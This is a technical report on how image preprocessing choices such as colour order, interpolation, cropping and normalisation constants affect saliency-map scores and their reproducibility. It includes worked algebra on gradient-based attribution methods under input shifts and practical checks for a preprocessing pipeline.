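# Image preprocessing and the reproducibility of saliency-map benchmarks

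## Saliency maps, their benchmarks and the steps an image passes through

A saliency map, which many papers call an attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a neural network. The network is usually an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a number for every class on its list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Researchers pick one of those numbers, compute the map for it and lay the map over the photograph as a heatmap. They use these maps because nobody can tell why a deep network made a decision by inspecting its parameters. A linear regression has only a few coefficients to inspect, but a deep network has millions of parameters, as Gomez and Mouchère (2023) note in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*.

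Dozens of methods can compute a saliency map, and their maps often disagree. In a benchmark, an evaluator runs several methods on the same network and images and scores each one. The score depends on the method and on how the evaluator resized the images, rescaled their colours and replaced any removed pixels. Papers often omit these settings, so a second team that guesses them differently can get a different score for the same method.

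### Two families of map

A gradient-based map consists of derivatives, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change in its value would change the class score a lot. If F_c(x) is the score of class c on image x, the plain version is |∂F_c/∂x|, which gives one number for each input value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass from output to input, so the map is as detailed as the image. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by its input value. Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a straight path from a reference image, often all black, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

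A class activation map, or CAM, is a weighted sum of the feature maps in one of a network's convolutional layers, usually the last. Each feature map is a small grid showing where in the image a learned pattern appears. CAM methods differ mainly in where they get the weights. The original CAM takes them from the final classification layer, so it works only on networks where that layer directly follows the feature maps. Grad-CAM works on many more networks because it averages the gradients of the class score over each feature map. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the change in the class score as the weight. All of these methods produce coarse maps. The map for a 224 × 224 pixel image is commonly 7 × 7 cells, so each cell represents a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and the map must be enlarged before it is laid over the image.

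RISE, which belongs to another family, masks the image at random and reruns the network about 8,000 times per image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods from four families on eight networks. Eight of the 13 methods were gradient-based or CAM methods.

### Three kinds of score

One way to score a map is to use it as a mask. The evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it so that the supposedly unimportant areas fade out, and runs the network on the result. If the map marked the right areas, the network's confidence in the class should stay about the same or rise. Average Drop measures how far confidence falls, and Average Increase counts the images for which it rises.

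Deletion removes pixels in steps, starting with those the saliency map marks as most important, and reruns the network after each step. An early, steep fall in the class score indicates a better map. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most important areas first, so an early rise in the class score is better. Both benchmarks plot the class score after each step and use the area under the curve as the map's score.

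Overlap scores compare the map with a box or outline around the object in the picture, without rerunning the network. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its single highest pixel lies inside the box. This test is easy to pass, since a random point landed in the box about 60% of the time in the image set that Nishankar and colleagues used. Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, a transformer network. When the researchers instead measured how much of the map's total weight fell inside the object's exact outline, the same maps got 0.51, against 0.18 for a random map.

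Gomez and Mouchère's more basic objection is that overlap measures the network along with the map. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and get a lower overlap score as a result.

### Why the scores carry the comparison

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) explain in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that a saliency map can't be checked against the right answer, because knowing that answer would require full insight into how the network reaches its decision, which is what people wanted the map to provide. A label marking where a dog is in an image does not help much, since it records what a person considers relevant, not what the network relied on.

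Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method measures importance against its own reference and by its own rules, so choosing between the maps amounts to choosing between the rules. Kindermans and colleagues describe an answer that can't be obtained, while Sarpong and Commey doubt that there is a single answer until somebody has fixed the assumptions. Either way, a benchmark on photographs has no known correct map to compare against.

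Artificial data are the exception, because reference explanations can be constructed for them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for simple binary images, time series and tables, then measures how closely each method's output agrees with the reference. A ranking of methods on such data may not hold for a large classifier of photographs.

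Nearly every paper prints a few example maps, but Gomez and Mouchère point out that a visual check cannot rank methods and that its outcome depends heavily on which images the researcher picked and on who is looking. Ranking methods therefore requires numerical scores, which are not very good for this either. *XAI-Units* (2025) describes them as a rough indication of how a method does relative to its competitors, with no absolute measure of quality in most cases. Gomez and Mouchère also found only limited agreement between metrics in their own benchmark. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable.

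Some of this conflict is real, because methods do behave differently on different networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each of their eight networks and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between the rankings, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relation. They attribute the conflicting findings between papers to researchers setting the details of the metrics inconsistently, including what replaces the removed pixels. That is plausible, but they held those details fixed in their experiment, so it doesn't measure how much of the conflict the inconsistency causes.

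### From file to network

A classifier does not take in an image file. Software first turns the file into an array of numbers of the right size and range, normally in this order:

1. Decoding turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. The colour order has to be right. Some libraries deliver red, green, blue (RGB) and others the reverse (BGR).
3. Resizing shrinks or enlarges the picture. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest old ones.
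4. Cropping cuts out a square, usually from the centre.
5. Scaling divides every value by 255, so that the range becomes 0 to 1.
6. Input normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, separately for each colour channel.

The formula for the last step is

x' = (x − mean) / sd

and the usual constants come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For red, green and blue the means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel, 0 in every channel before this step, becomes roughly −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80. A value of 0 after the step no longer stands for black but for the mean colour, a warm mid-grey.

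Resizing and cropping determine which part of a photograph reaches the network. The *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library, covers ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. For the older set of trained weights, it gives a resize to 256 pixels and a central crop of 224. If the resize applies to the shorter side, a 500 × 375 photograph keeps about 57% of its area. The newer weights call for a resize to 232, which keeps about 70%. *COOkeD* (2025), a study of how to detect images unlike those a classifier was built for, resizes the shorter side to 224 before the crop and so keeps 75%. Nishankar and colleagues report a resize to 224 × 224 and no crop. Taken literally, this keeps the whole photograph but makes objects a quarter narrower than they should be.

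The ImageNet constants have a small reproducibility problem of their own. According to an older edition of PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, they were computed roughly by resizing and cropping a subset of the training images, taking the mean and standard deviation of each image, and averaging them. Nobody can check the figures exactly, because the record of which images were in the subset "is lost". This does little harm in practice, since a user needs the constants that went into training the network, whether or not they describe ImageNet perfectly.

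The constants therefore depend on the network rather than the images. *COOkeD* normalises the same photographs with the ImageNet constants for an ordinary classifier and with slightly different ones (means of about 0.481, 0.458 and 0.408) for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation with the transformer ViT-B/16, while Nishankar and colleagues used the ImageNet constants with a ViT-B/16. Both choices may be right, because several sets of trained weights share that name, but a reader who knows only the name can't tell which constants to use.

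### Three ways preprocessing enters

Recoding changes how the image is written down without changing any prediction. Suppose a unit in the network's first layer computes w·x + b, and somebody subtracts a constant m from every image. Adding w·m to b makes up for it:

w·(x − m) + (b + w·m) = w·x + b

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before. Recoding also happens in ordinary practice. Some released models normalise the input inside the network, and *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a test suite for models of satellite images, has a setting that passes pixels to such models unchanged. Moving normalisation from the data pipeline into the model does not change the predictions, but it changes what counts as "the input", so a saliency method that differentiates with respect to the input, or multiplies by it, can return a different map. Kindermans and colleagues gave the name "input invariance"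 to the requirement that the map stay the same in such cases, and showed that several methods violate it.

Pipeline mismatch occurs when the evaluator prepares images differently from the training images, which changes the predictions and has no offsetting benefit. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* currently states that there is no standard way to preprocess images, that the right way can vary even between versions of a model's weights, and that the wrong way may lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs. An example of a large error comes from *geo-eval-harness*. Dividing raw Sentinel-2 satellite values by 10,000 gives the range that some models need, but if a dataset already stores the converted values, the same division makes them 10,000 times too small. Errors of that size are noticed quickly, but a wrong crop or slightly wrong normalization constants can leave the top class unchanged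 on most images and still alter the confidence values used in a saliency score.

Preprocessing can also affect how the metric is computed, even when the original image is correctly prepared for the network. Masking and deletion scores rely on altered images, and the programmer must choose whether to alter the pixels before or after input normalisation. A pixel set to 0 before normalisation becomes black, while one set to 0 afterwards becomes grey. The same choice arises outside saliency research. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* tests classifiers on noisy and blurred photographs, and specifies that the noise and blur were applied to the unnormalised RGB images, before the standard steps. Most readers would have guessed this order, but stating it means they don't have to guess.

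### Words with more than one meaning

"Normalization" and "baseline" are ambiguous in this literature, and the paper by Nishankar and colleagues uses each in three senses. "Normalization" refers to the step with the ImageNet constants, the rescaling of finished heatmaps to the range 0 to 1, and a layer inside a transformer; at one point "input normalization" refers to the layer. "Baseline" refers to the image from which Integrated Gradients starts, the values that replace removed pixels, and the score that a random map would get. This usage is normal for the field. The terms below distinguish these meanings.

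| Term | Meaning | Usual name in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Input normalisation | Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, per colour channel, before the image enters the network | normalisation |
| Map normalisation | Rescaling the finished saliency map, for example to the range 0 to 1 | normalisation |
| Reference image | The image that a saliency method treats as the absence of information, such as all black | baseline |
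| Replacement value | What a metric puts in place of the pixels it removes | baseline |
| Baseline method | An existing saliency method that serves as the comparison for a new one | baseline |

"Baseline" on its own means a baseline method from here on.

"Reproduce" also needs a definition. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have been confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A result now counts as reproduced if an independent group obtains it with the authors' own code and data, and as replicated if the group develops everything itself. Badges from before the change use the two words the other way round. This report uses "repeat" for running the same code again and "reproduce" for writing new code from the published description, which ACM would now call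 replication.

For preprocessing, there is a large difference between rerunning the original code and writing new code. The original code contains every setting, including any mistakes, so a result can be repeated without anyone knowing what the settings were. Someone writing new code has only the paper to go by, and has to guess the resize or the replacement value if the paper omits it.

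## Setting up the image pipeline and checking it

Most measurements of pipeline mismatch come from engineers who move classifiers onto phones and other small devices, where the software that prepares an image often differs from the software used in training. They change one step at a time and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. *ML-EXray* (2021), which presents a debugging tool for apps on such devices, reports an experiment of this kind on several standard networks. A different resizing function changed top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the right one) by 1–3%. The wrong colour order lowered it by 7–19%, the wrong value range by up to 20%, and rotating the images by 90 degrees by 21–39%.

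The small losses are the harder problem for a saliency benchmark, because an evaluator who misses them computes maps and scores from slightly wrong images.

### Colour order and value range

OpenCV, a popular image library, loads images with the blue channel first for historical reasons, while PyTorch and TensorFlow networks usually expect red first. In *MLModelScope*, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) ran six networks on the whole ImageNet validation set with the wrong colour order, and all six lost between 11 and 14 points of top-1 accuracy. VGG16 fell from 73.23% to 59.17%, so it still classified about four-fifths as many images correctly as before. Someone testing the pipeline on ten photographs could easily blame the network for the extra mistakes. Confusing arrays that list the colour channel first with arrays that list it last does so much damage that Dakkak and colleagues left it out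 of their table.

The value range causes trouble because old and new conventions are both in use. In *How to preprocess input for pre trained networks?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user remembers subtracting 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68 for a VGG network. Dividing these by 255 gives 0.408, 0.458 and 0.485, which are almost exactly the ImageNet means in reverse order, so the figures belong to a pipeline with blue first and values from 0 to 255. According to the reply, all of PyTorch's pretrained image networks share one red-first normalisation, but PyTorch's current documentation shows that this is no longer true.

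### What happens to one red pixel

A red value of 0.8 (204 on the scale from 0 to 255) can reach the network as different numbers, depending on the preprocessing convention.

| Preparation | Calculation | Value entering the network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet constants | (0.8 − 0.485) / 0.229 | 1.376 |
| Mean and standard deviation of 0.5 | (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No normalisation | none | 0.8 |
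| Mean shift on the 0–255 scale | 204 − 123.68 | 80.32 |
| ImageNet constants, division by 255 forgotten | (204 − 0.485) / 0.229 | 888.7 |

The first four are each correct for some network, and the fifth is a bug. Saliency papers use more than one of them. *Score-CAM* (2019) and its successor *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) apply the ImageNet constants to values between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses a ResNet-50 from Keras, another programming library, and applies a mean shift.

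Some algebra shows what the wrong constants do to a picture. Suppose a network learned from images with the ImageNet constants, and the evaluator uses 0.5 for the mean and the standard deviation. A red value x then has the same effect as a correctly prepared red value of

0.485 + 0.229 · (x − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.256 + 0.458x

Black turns into 0.256 and white into 0.714, so the network gets a washed-out photograph with less than half the original contrast. Leaving out normalisation is worse, since the range shrinks to between 0.485 and 0.714. A network can often still recognise a dog in a washed-out photograph, but its confidence may well change. Mismatch differs from recoding because in recoding the first layer makes up for the change.

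Library defaults make the mistake easy. The pytorch-grad-cam library computes many kinds of saliency map, and its package page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists serving as a benchmark for research among its aims. In one circulating copy of its image-preparation function, the mean and standard deviation both default to 0.5, while the library's tutorial passes in the ImageNet values. The red pixel becomes 1.376 with the tutorial's values and 0.6 with that copy's defaults. Defaults can change between versions, so it is worth checking the current code before relying on either number.

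In *Understanding Image Normalization in CNNs*, Perrinet (2024) concludes that the normalization constants can vary widely, provided one can retrain the network. He trained LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, at 225 combinations of mean and standard deviation. Accuracy varied little over most of that grid, and at a poor setting he could recover the lost accuracy by rescaling the first layer's starting weights. He reports similar robustness for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A saliency benchmark normally uses released weights without retraining, so his conclusion doesn't apply to most of its users.

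The ResNet-18 result is also hard to interpret. As printed, the training loop runs zero times by default, so Perrinet may have tested the released weights without retraining them. If so, the experiment would be evidence that accuracy changes little even when the constants are quite wrong, which is a reason not to rely on accuracy as a check. He didn't measure saliency maps.

Medical imaging has further conventions for normalisation. *A hybrid ConvNeXt-ViT framework with differential evolution optimization for breast cancer classification* rescales each mammogram by its own darkest and brightest values, so the same tissue brightness can become different input values in two images. *An Aggregated-Based Deep Learning Method for Leukemic B-lymphoblast Classification* compares normalisation by each image's mean, the training set's mean and the ImageNet mean. These researchers train networks on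 their own data, so any of these choices can be right for them. Anyone who later explains the network has to use the same normalisation, so *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* recommends reporting the strategy.

### Decoding and interpolation

Two libraries can return different pixels for the same JPEG file, because the JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to agree bit for bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out. This matters little in practice, at least for the common Python libraries. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such software differences, tested a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow, Python's usual image library. The model scored 76.430% with Pillow and 76.426% with OpenCV, but 75.310% with a third decoder, FFmpeg.

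Interpolation has a bigger effect, and the filter's name alone doesn't fully specify it. Another ResNet-50 in *SysNoise*, trained with Pillow's bilinear filter, scored 76.57% with that filter and 76.51% with Pillow's bicubic one. OpenCV's bilinear filter gave 75.35% and its bicubic filter 74.07%. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest original pixel, gave about 72% in both libraries. Switching from bilinear to bicubic within Pillow therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points, while switching from Pillow's bilinear filter to OpenCV's lowered it by 1.22 points.

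The likely reason is antialiasing. When Pillow shrinks an image, it widens its filter so that every old pixel contributes. OpenCV's bilinear mode uses only the four nearest old pixels, however strong the reduction. If a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph shrinks to 256 pixels on its short side, each new pixel stands for about 137 old ones. OpenCV's bilinear filter ignores all but four of them, which turns fine texture into false patterns. Even the two libraries' nearest-neighbour filters copy different pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) demonstrates this with a synthetic 6 × 6 image that comes out entirely black in Pillow and white in OpenCV. Ordinary photographs show much smaller differences, though the paper finds them large enough to change some predictions.

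For PyTorch networks, Pillow's bilinear filter is the natural first guess, since *RobustART* (2021) identifies it as the default in PyTorch's official training example. But *DeepInsight-Net*, a classifier of cervical cells, uses bicubic interpolation to preserve the edges of cell nuclei, so anyone explaining that network needs bicubic as well. The effect of a wrong guess depends on the network. In *SysNoise*, ResNet-50 lost an average of 0.75 points across the alternative resizing methods and Swin-Base, a large transformer, lost 0.21, while a tiny network for microcontrollers lost 4.02 on average and 9.31 in the worst case.

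### Cropping, squashing and object boxes

*Score-CAM* reports that its images are resized to 224 × 224 with no preprocessing beyond scaling and normalisation. Taken literally, this means squashing the images, but the phrase could also be shorthand for resizing and cropping. The table shows how four ways of reaching that size change a 500 × 375 photograph and an object box that runs from 20 to 140 pixels across and from 100 to 300 pixels down in the original.

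| Preparation | Area kept | Shape of objects | Box across | Box down | Part of box in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short side to 256, central crop of 224 | 57% | unchanged | 0–37 | 52–189 | 45% |
| Central square, then resize to 224 | 75% | unchanged | 0–46 | 60–179 | 65% |
| Resize to 256 × 256, central crop of 224 | 77% | a quarter narrower | 0–56 | 52–189 | 91% |
| Resize to 224 × 224 | 100% | a quarter narrower | 9–63 | 60–179 | 100% |

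All four are in use. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) follows the first row, and *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) follows the second. A ResNet helper in the explanation library DIANNA (*Source code for _image_utils*) resizes images directly to 224 × 224 when loading them, as in the last row.

The first and third rows both appear in tutorials for the same explanation library. Salesforce's *Grad-CAM for image classification (PyTorch)* uses Resize(256), which sets the short side, while Salesforce's *Integrated-gradient for image classification (PyTorch)* uses Resize((256, 256)), which squashes the picture into a square. Anyone who ran both tutorials to compare the methods would be comparing maps of different images. The second tutorial also describes its network as a ResNet but loads Inception-v3, which normally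 takes 299 × 299 pixels but gets 224 × 224 here.

Preprocessing an image twice is another geometric fault. Some test sets contain images already cropped to 224 × 224. Enlarging these to 256 and cropping them again discards 23% of the area and blurs the rest. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* skips both steps for such images and notes that some earlier work did not.

Any score that uses an object box needs the box in the same coordinates as the map. For the first row of the table, the conversion is

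x' = 0.683x − 58.7
y' = 0.683y − 16

followed by cutting off whatever falls outside the range 0 to 224. Suppose the evaluator forgets this and places the original box on the 224-pixel map. A map that spread its weight evenly over the visible part of the object, and nowhere else, would then have only 30% of its weight inside the box. With the conversion, it would have 100%.

The reverse conversion matters for figures in a paper. In an example from *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the saliency map covers only the central square that the network received. Stretching that map over the full photograph would move the highlights away from the centre.

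Cropping can cut off part of the object, which no conversion can restore. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) draws a box around the main highlighted region of each map and counts it as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together) is above 0.5. In the first row of the table, only 45% of the object's box is in view, so even a perfect map scores at most 0.45 and fails if the evaluator uses the full box. Squashing keeps the whole object in view but distorts it. According to the paper, earlier works differ in whether they crop or squash.

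### Effects on the maps' scores

That paper also contains the only direct measurement of how a preprocessing choice affects a saliency score. Its method's localisation error (the percentage of boxes that fail the 0.5 test) differed by 0.6% (presumably percentage points) between cropping and squashing. The paper describes this difference as small, but it could account for the method's whole lead. The method had an error of 36.1%, and the closest competitor without box labels had 36.7%, a figure taken from earlier publications. By comparison, the method's error stayed between 36.0% and 36.3% across ten training runs.

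For Deletion, Insertion and Average Drop, no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the decoder, the colour order or the interpolation filter. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods, but the setting they varied was what replaces the removed pixels. The medical studies judge preprocessing by its effect on classification performance. The mammography study found that images of 512 × 512 pixels improved performance by less than 0.8% over 224 × 224, and settled on the smaller size. That choice is sensible for a classifier, but the study acknowledges that shrinking images may lose small calcium deposits, and a saliency map cannot point to a deposit that resizing has removed.

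Mismatch probably affects these scores, because they are made of class confidences and mismatch changes those. It is less clear whether it changes the ranking of methods, since the order would stay the same if a fault moved every method's score by the same amount. An experiment on satellite images gives some reason to think the ranking could change. *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks* (2023) compares two ways of pretraining a ResNet-18, on images at their original 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged to 224 × 224. Enlarging helped both, but not equally, and the paper concludes that an apparent clear win for one of them in earlier work did not hold up. This is only an analogy, because the experiment ranked networks rather than saliency methods.

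### Three checks, in order

**One check is to compare a tensor with a stored copy.** The tensor is the final array of numbers that enters the network. If the original code is available, its output for one photograph can be saved and compared with the new pipeline's output. Otherwise, the preprocessing that PyTorch supplies with the weights can serve as the reference. *RobustART* describes ImageNet-S, a dataset that applies the same idea on a large scale by storing images as arrays after decoding and resizing, so everybody starts from identical pixels.

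The test photograph should be colourful, finely textured and not square. A grey picture would hide a colour swap, and a square one would hide the difference between the two Salesforce tutorials.

The pattern of differences between the two arrays usually shows which step is at fault. With ImageNet constants, one step on the 0–255 scale equals about 0.017 in the red channel, so differences around a millionth are harmless rounding. Differences of a few steps suggest a mismatch in the decoder or the resizing filter. In *SysNoise*, differences from resizing often lay along the edges and corners of objects. The normalisation constants are wrong if a linear formula converts one array into the other, and the colour order is wrong if reversing the channels makes them match. *ML-EXray* automates the channel test in a few lines of code.

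**Reproducing the published accuracy** on the full validation set tests whether the pipeline treats every image correctly and whether the right weights are in place. One matching tensor doesn't prove either. A subset is much weaker evidence than the full set. Stassin et al. and Wang et al. both used 2,000 ImageNet images for their saliency scores, which is a common number. At an accuracy of 76%, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is more than the average loss from a wrong resizing method on ResNet-50.

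Even on the full set, an accuracy check can miss a fault. Inception-v3 expects a central crop of 87.5% of each side before resizing. When Dakkak and colleagues left out the crop, top-1 accuracy fell from 78.41% to 78.27%, and top-5 accuracy rose slightly. An evaluator would probably have accepted that result, although the network received 31% more of each picture and every converted object box would have been in the wrong place. The other five networks lost 1.4 to 2.0 points.

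Accuracy misses such faults partly because new errors and new successes cancel out. A fall of 0.14 points is a net loss of 70 images out of 50,000, which could mean 70 new errors or 2,070 new errors and 2,000 new successes. Accuracy also isn't affected by changes in confidence as long as the right class stays on top. Suppose a network gives "tabby cat" a confidence of 0.90 on the full image and 0.72 on the masked one, a drop of 20%. If a fault lowers the full-image confidence to 0.80 but doesn't change the masked one, the drop is 10%. The network still picks the right class, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the saliency method's score looks twice as good.

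**Comparing class confidences.** One check is to run about a hundred images through the reference pipeline and the new one, with the same weights, and compare the confidence in the chosen class for each image. The largest difference is more informative than the average, which can hide a fault that affects only very wide or very small pictures. There is no standard tolerance, but the differences should be well below the gaps between the methods being compared, which can be tiny. In Wang and colleagues' results on VGG16, six CAM methods have Average Drops between 89.01% and 90.92%, and Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ are 0.07 percentage points apart.

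## Computing gradient-based maps when the input is shifted or rescaled

Recoding the input can change a saliency map even when every class confidence matches the original pipeline's, so checks on accuracy or confidence can't detect the recoding. Whether the map changes depends on the method, and for most gradient-based methods a few lines of algebra show whether it does.

### Adding a constant

Suppose every image x1 becomes x2 = x1 + m. The constant m can be one number, one number per colour channel or even a whole picture, as long as every image gets the same m. As in the earlier example of recoding, a new first-layer bias makes up for the shift:

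b2 = b1 − w·m

The gradients don't change either. The new network computes f2(x2) = f1(x2 − m), and subtracting a constant from the input doesn't change the slope at the corresponding point. A plain gradient map is therefore identical in both encodings, and so is a Grad-CAM map, which depends only on activations and their gradients.

This rule fails at the image border in most convolutional networks, because they pad the image with zeros so that the filters fit at the edges. Those zeros represent black if pixels run from 0 to 1, but white if they run from −1 to 0. The new bias is correct only if every weight in the filter multiplies a shifted value. The weights over the padding still multiply 0, so the unit's value before activation is off by −m times the sum of those weights. With m = −1, a 3 × 3 averaging filter would be off by 1/3 along an edge and by 5/9 in a corner.

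The first layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 filters with a stride of two and three pixels of padding. About 5% of its output positions overlap the padding, and later layers spread the resulting error inwards. Padding with m instead of 0 fixes this. It is simpler to subtract m in a separate step before the network, so that the padding happens in the original encoding.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

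Input normalisation also rescales the image. Let F be the network that takes normalised values x', and let G be the same network with the normalisation built in, so that it takes values x from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂x' = sd · ∂G/∂x

With the ImageNet constants, gradients for the normalised input are therefore less than a quarter of the size of the raw ones.

Normalisation barely changes how a saliency map ranks pixels. A common way to score a pixel is to add up the absolute gradients of its three colour channels. Normalisation weights each channel's gradient by that channel's standard deviation, and the largest standard deviation is only about 2% above the smallest, so two pixels can swap places only if their scores were already within about 2% of each other. Deletion and Insertion depend only on the ranking, so they should hardly change. The ranking could change more for satellite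 images if their channels have very different standard deviations.

Metrics that depend on the size of a map's values can change a lot, and Stassin and colleagues include several in their comparison. Effective Complexity counts the values in a map that exceed a threshold, so the count can fall sharply if the values shrink and the threshold stays the same. The Local Lipschitz Estimate measures how consistent maps are between neighbouring images, normally by dividing the change in the map by the distance between the images. For plain gradients, normalisation shrinks the change in the map by a factor of about 4.4 and increases the distance by the same factor. This makes the estimate about 20 times smaller, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the method is much more stable.

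Sparseness and Complexity, also in that comparison, use each pixel's share of the total, so a factor common to all pixels does not change them. Dividing each map by its own maximum before scoring also removes the factor, which is one reason to report map normalisation separately from input normalisation.

### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Rescaling the input doesn't change gradient times input, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the input grows, but shifting the input does. On a normalised image, the method computes the gradient with respect to the raw pixels times (x − mean). The standard deviation cancels out, but the result still depends on the mean.

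A model with two input pixels, a and b, shows how shifting or rescaling the input can distort a gradient-based map. Let f = 2a − b + 0.5, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2.

| Encoding | Input (a, b) | Gradient | Bias | Gradient times input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (2, −1) | 0.5 | (1.8, −0.2) | 2.1 |
| 0 to 255 | (229.5, 51) | (0.0078, −0.0039) | 0.5 | (1.8, −0.2) | 2.1 |
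| −1 to 0 | (−0.1, −0.8) | (2, −1) | 1.5 | (−0.2, 0.8) | 2.1 |
| Mean 0.485, sd 0.229 | (1.812, −1.245) | (0.458, −0.229) | 0.985 | (0.83, 0.285) | 2.1 |

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a receives nearly all the attribution and b's attribution is slightly negative. After a shift of −1, b receives all the positive attribution and a's is negative. After normalisation, both attributions are positive. The output is the same in every encoding because the bias offsets any change in the two pixels' contributions. A Deletion test would remove a first in three of the four encodings and b first in the other.

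The multiplication also creates a blind spot, since a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this with a synthetic image that contains a black box. Rectified Gradient, which ends by multiplying by the input, removed the box from the map completely, but highlighted it when that last step was left out. The paper also found that scaling or normalising the pixels doesn't remove the bias. This is consistent with the algebra, since normalisation moves the blind spot from black to the mean colour.

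### The MNIST experiment

Kindermans and colleagues tested how shifting the input affects saliency methods. They used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units for ten epochs on pixels from 0 to 1. They made a second network for pixels from −1 to 0 by adjusting the first-layer biases, without further training. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. The paper at one point calls the network convolutional, but it describes a fully connected one, which has no padding that could affect the comparison.

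They repeated the comparison with two shifts that vary across the image: a checkerboard and a hand-drawn cat. The table gives the outcome for each method.

| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same map | same map, by the algebra |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | same map | different |
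| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | different | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

Guided Backprop alters the backward pass so that only positive signals get through. PatternNet and PatternAttribution use patterns estimated from the training data.

The cat is the most striking case. Kindermans and colleagues picked a digit x with gradient g, chose a drawing s that they wanted to appear as the explanation, and set

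m = s / g − x

Gradient times input for the shifted digit is then g · (x + m) = s, so the map is the drawing s. Kindermans and colleagues clipped m to the range −0.3 to 0.3 to keep the digit visible, and a cat still appeared in the maps of every attribution method except PatternAttribution. Doing this requires control over both the image encoding and the first-layer biases, so it's unlikely to happen by accident. They worry more about audio and language, where a planted explanation would be less obvious than a cat on top of a digit.

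The evidence consists of heatmaps for example digits. The paper doesn't measure how much the maps differ or report benchmark scores, so it shows that these methods can fail but not how much a ranking of methods would change.

### Why the reference decides the result for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients exists because a gradient at a single point can miss an input that clearly matters. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 is what brought the output to 1. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference r and computes

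(x − r) × (average gradient on the straight line from r to x)

With r = 0, this is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the input gets the credit.

Shifting the encoding by −1 changes the input to 1 and the function to 1 − max(0, −x). If the reference stays at 0, the line from 0 to 1 covers only the flat part of the function, so the input gets a score of 0. If the reference also moves to −1, the score is 1 again. The same holds for any network and any shift m, because moving r by m along with the input leaves x − r unchanged, and the line passes through corresponding points, where the gradients are equal.

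This explains both results on MNIST. Kindermans and colleagues defined the black reference as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other, so it shifted with the images. The zero vector stayed the same, so it represented a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The black reference also fails under a checkerboard shift, because two black pixels can then have different values and a single lowest value can match only one of them.

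The scores in an Integrated Gradients map for input x and reference r add up to f(x) − f(r). In the two-pixel example, they add up to 1.6 with a black reference, 0.6 with a white one and 1.115 with the mean grey. All three maps are correct, but they compare the input with different references. If a paper only mentions a "zero baseline", the reader has to guess which reference it used.

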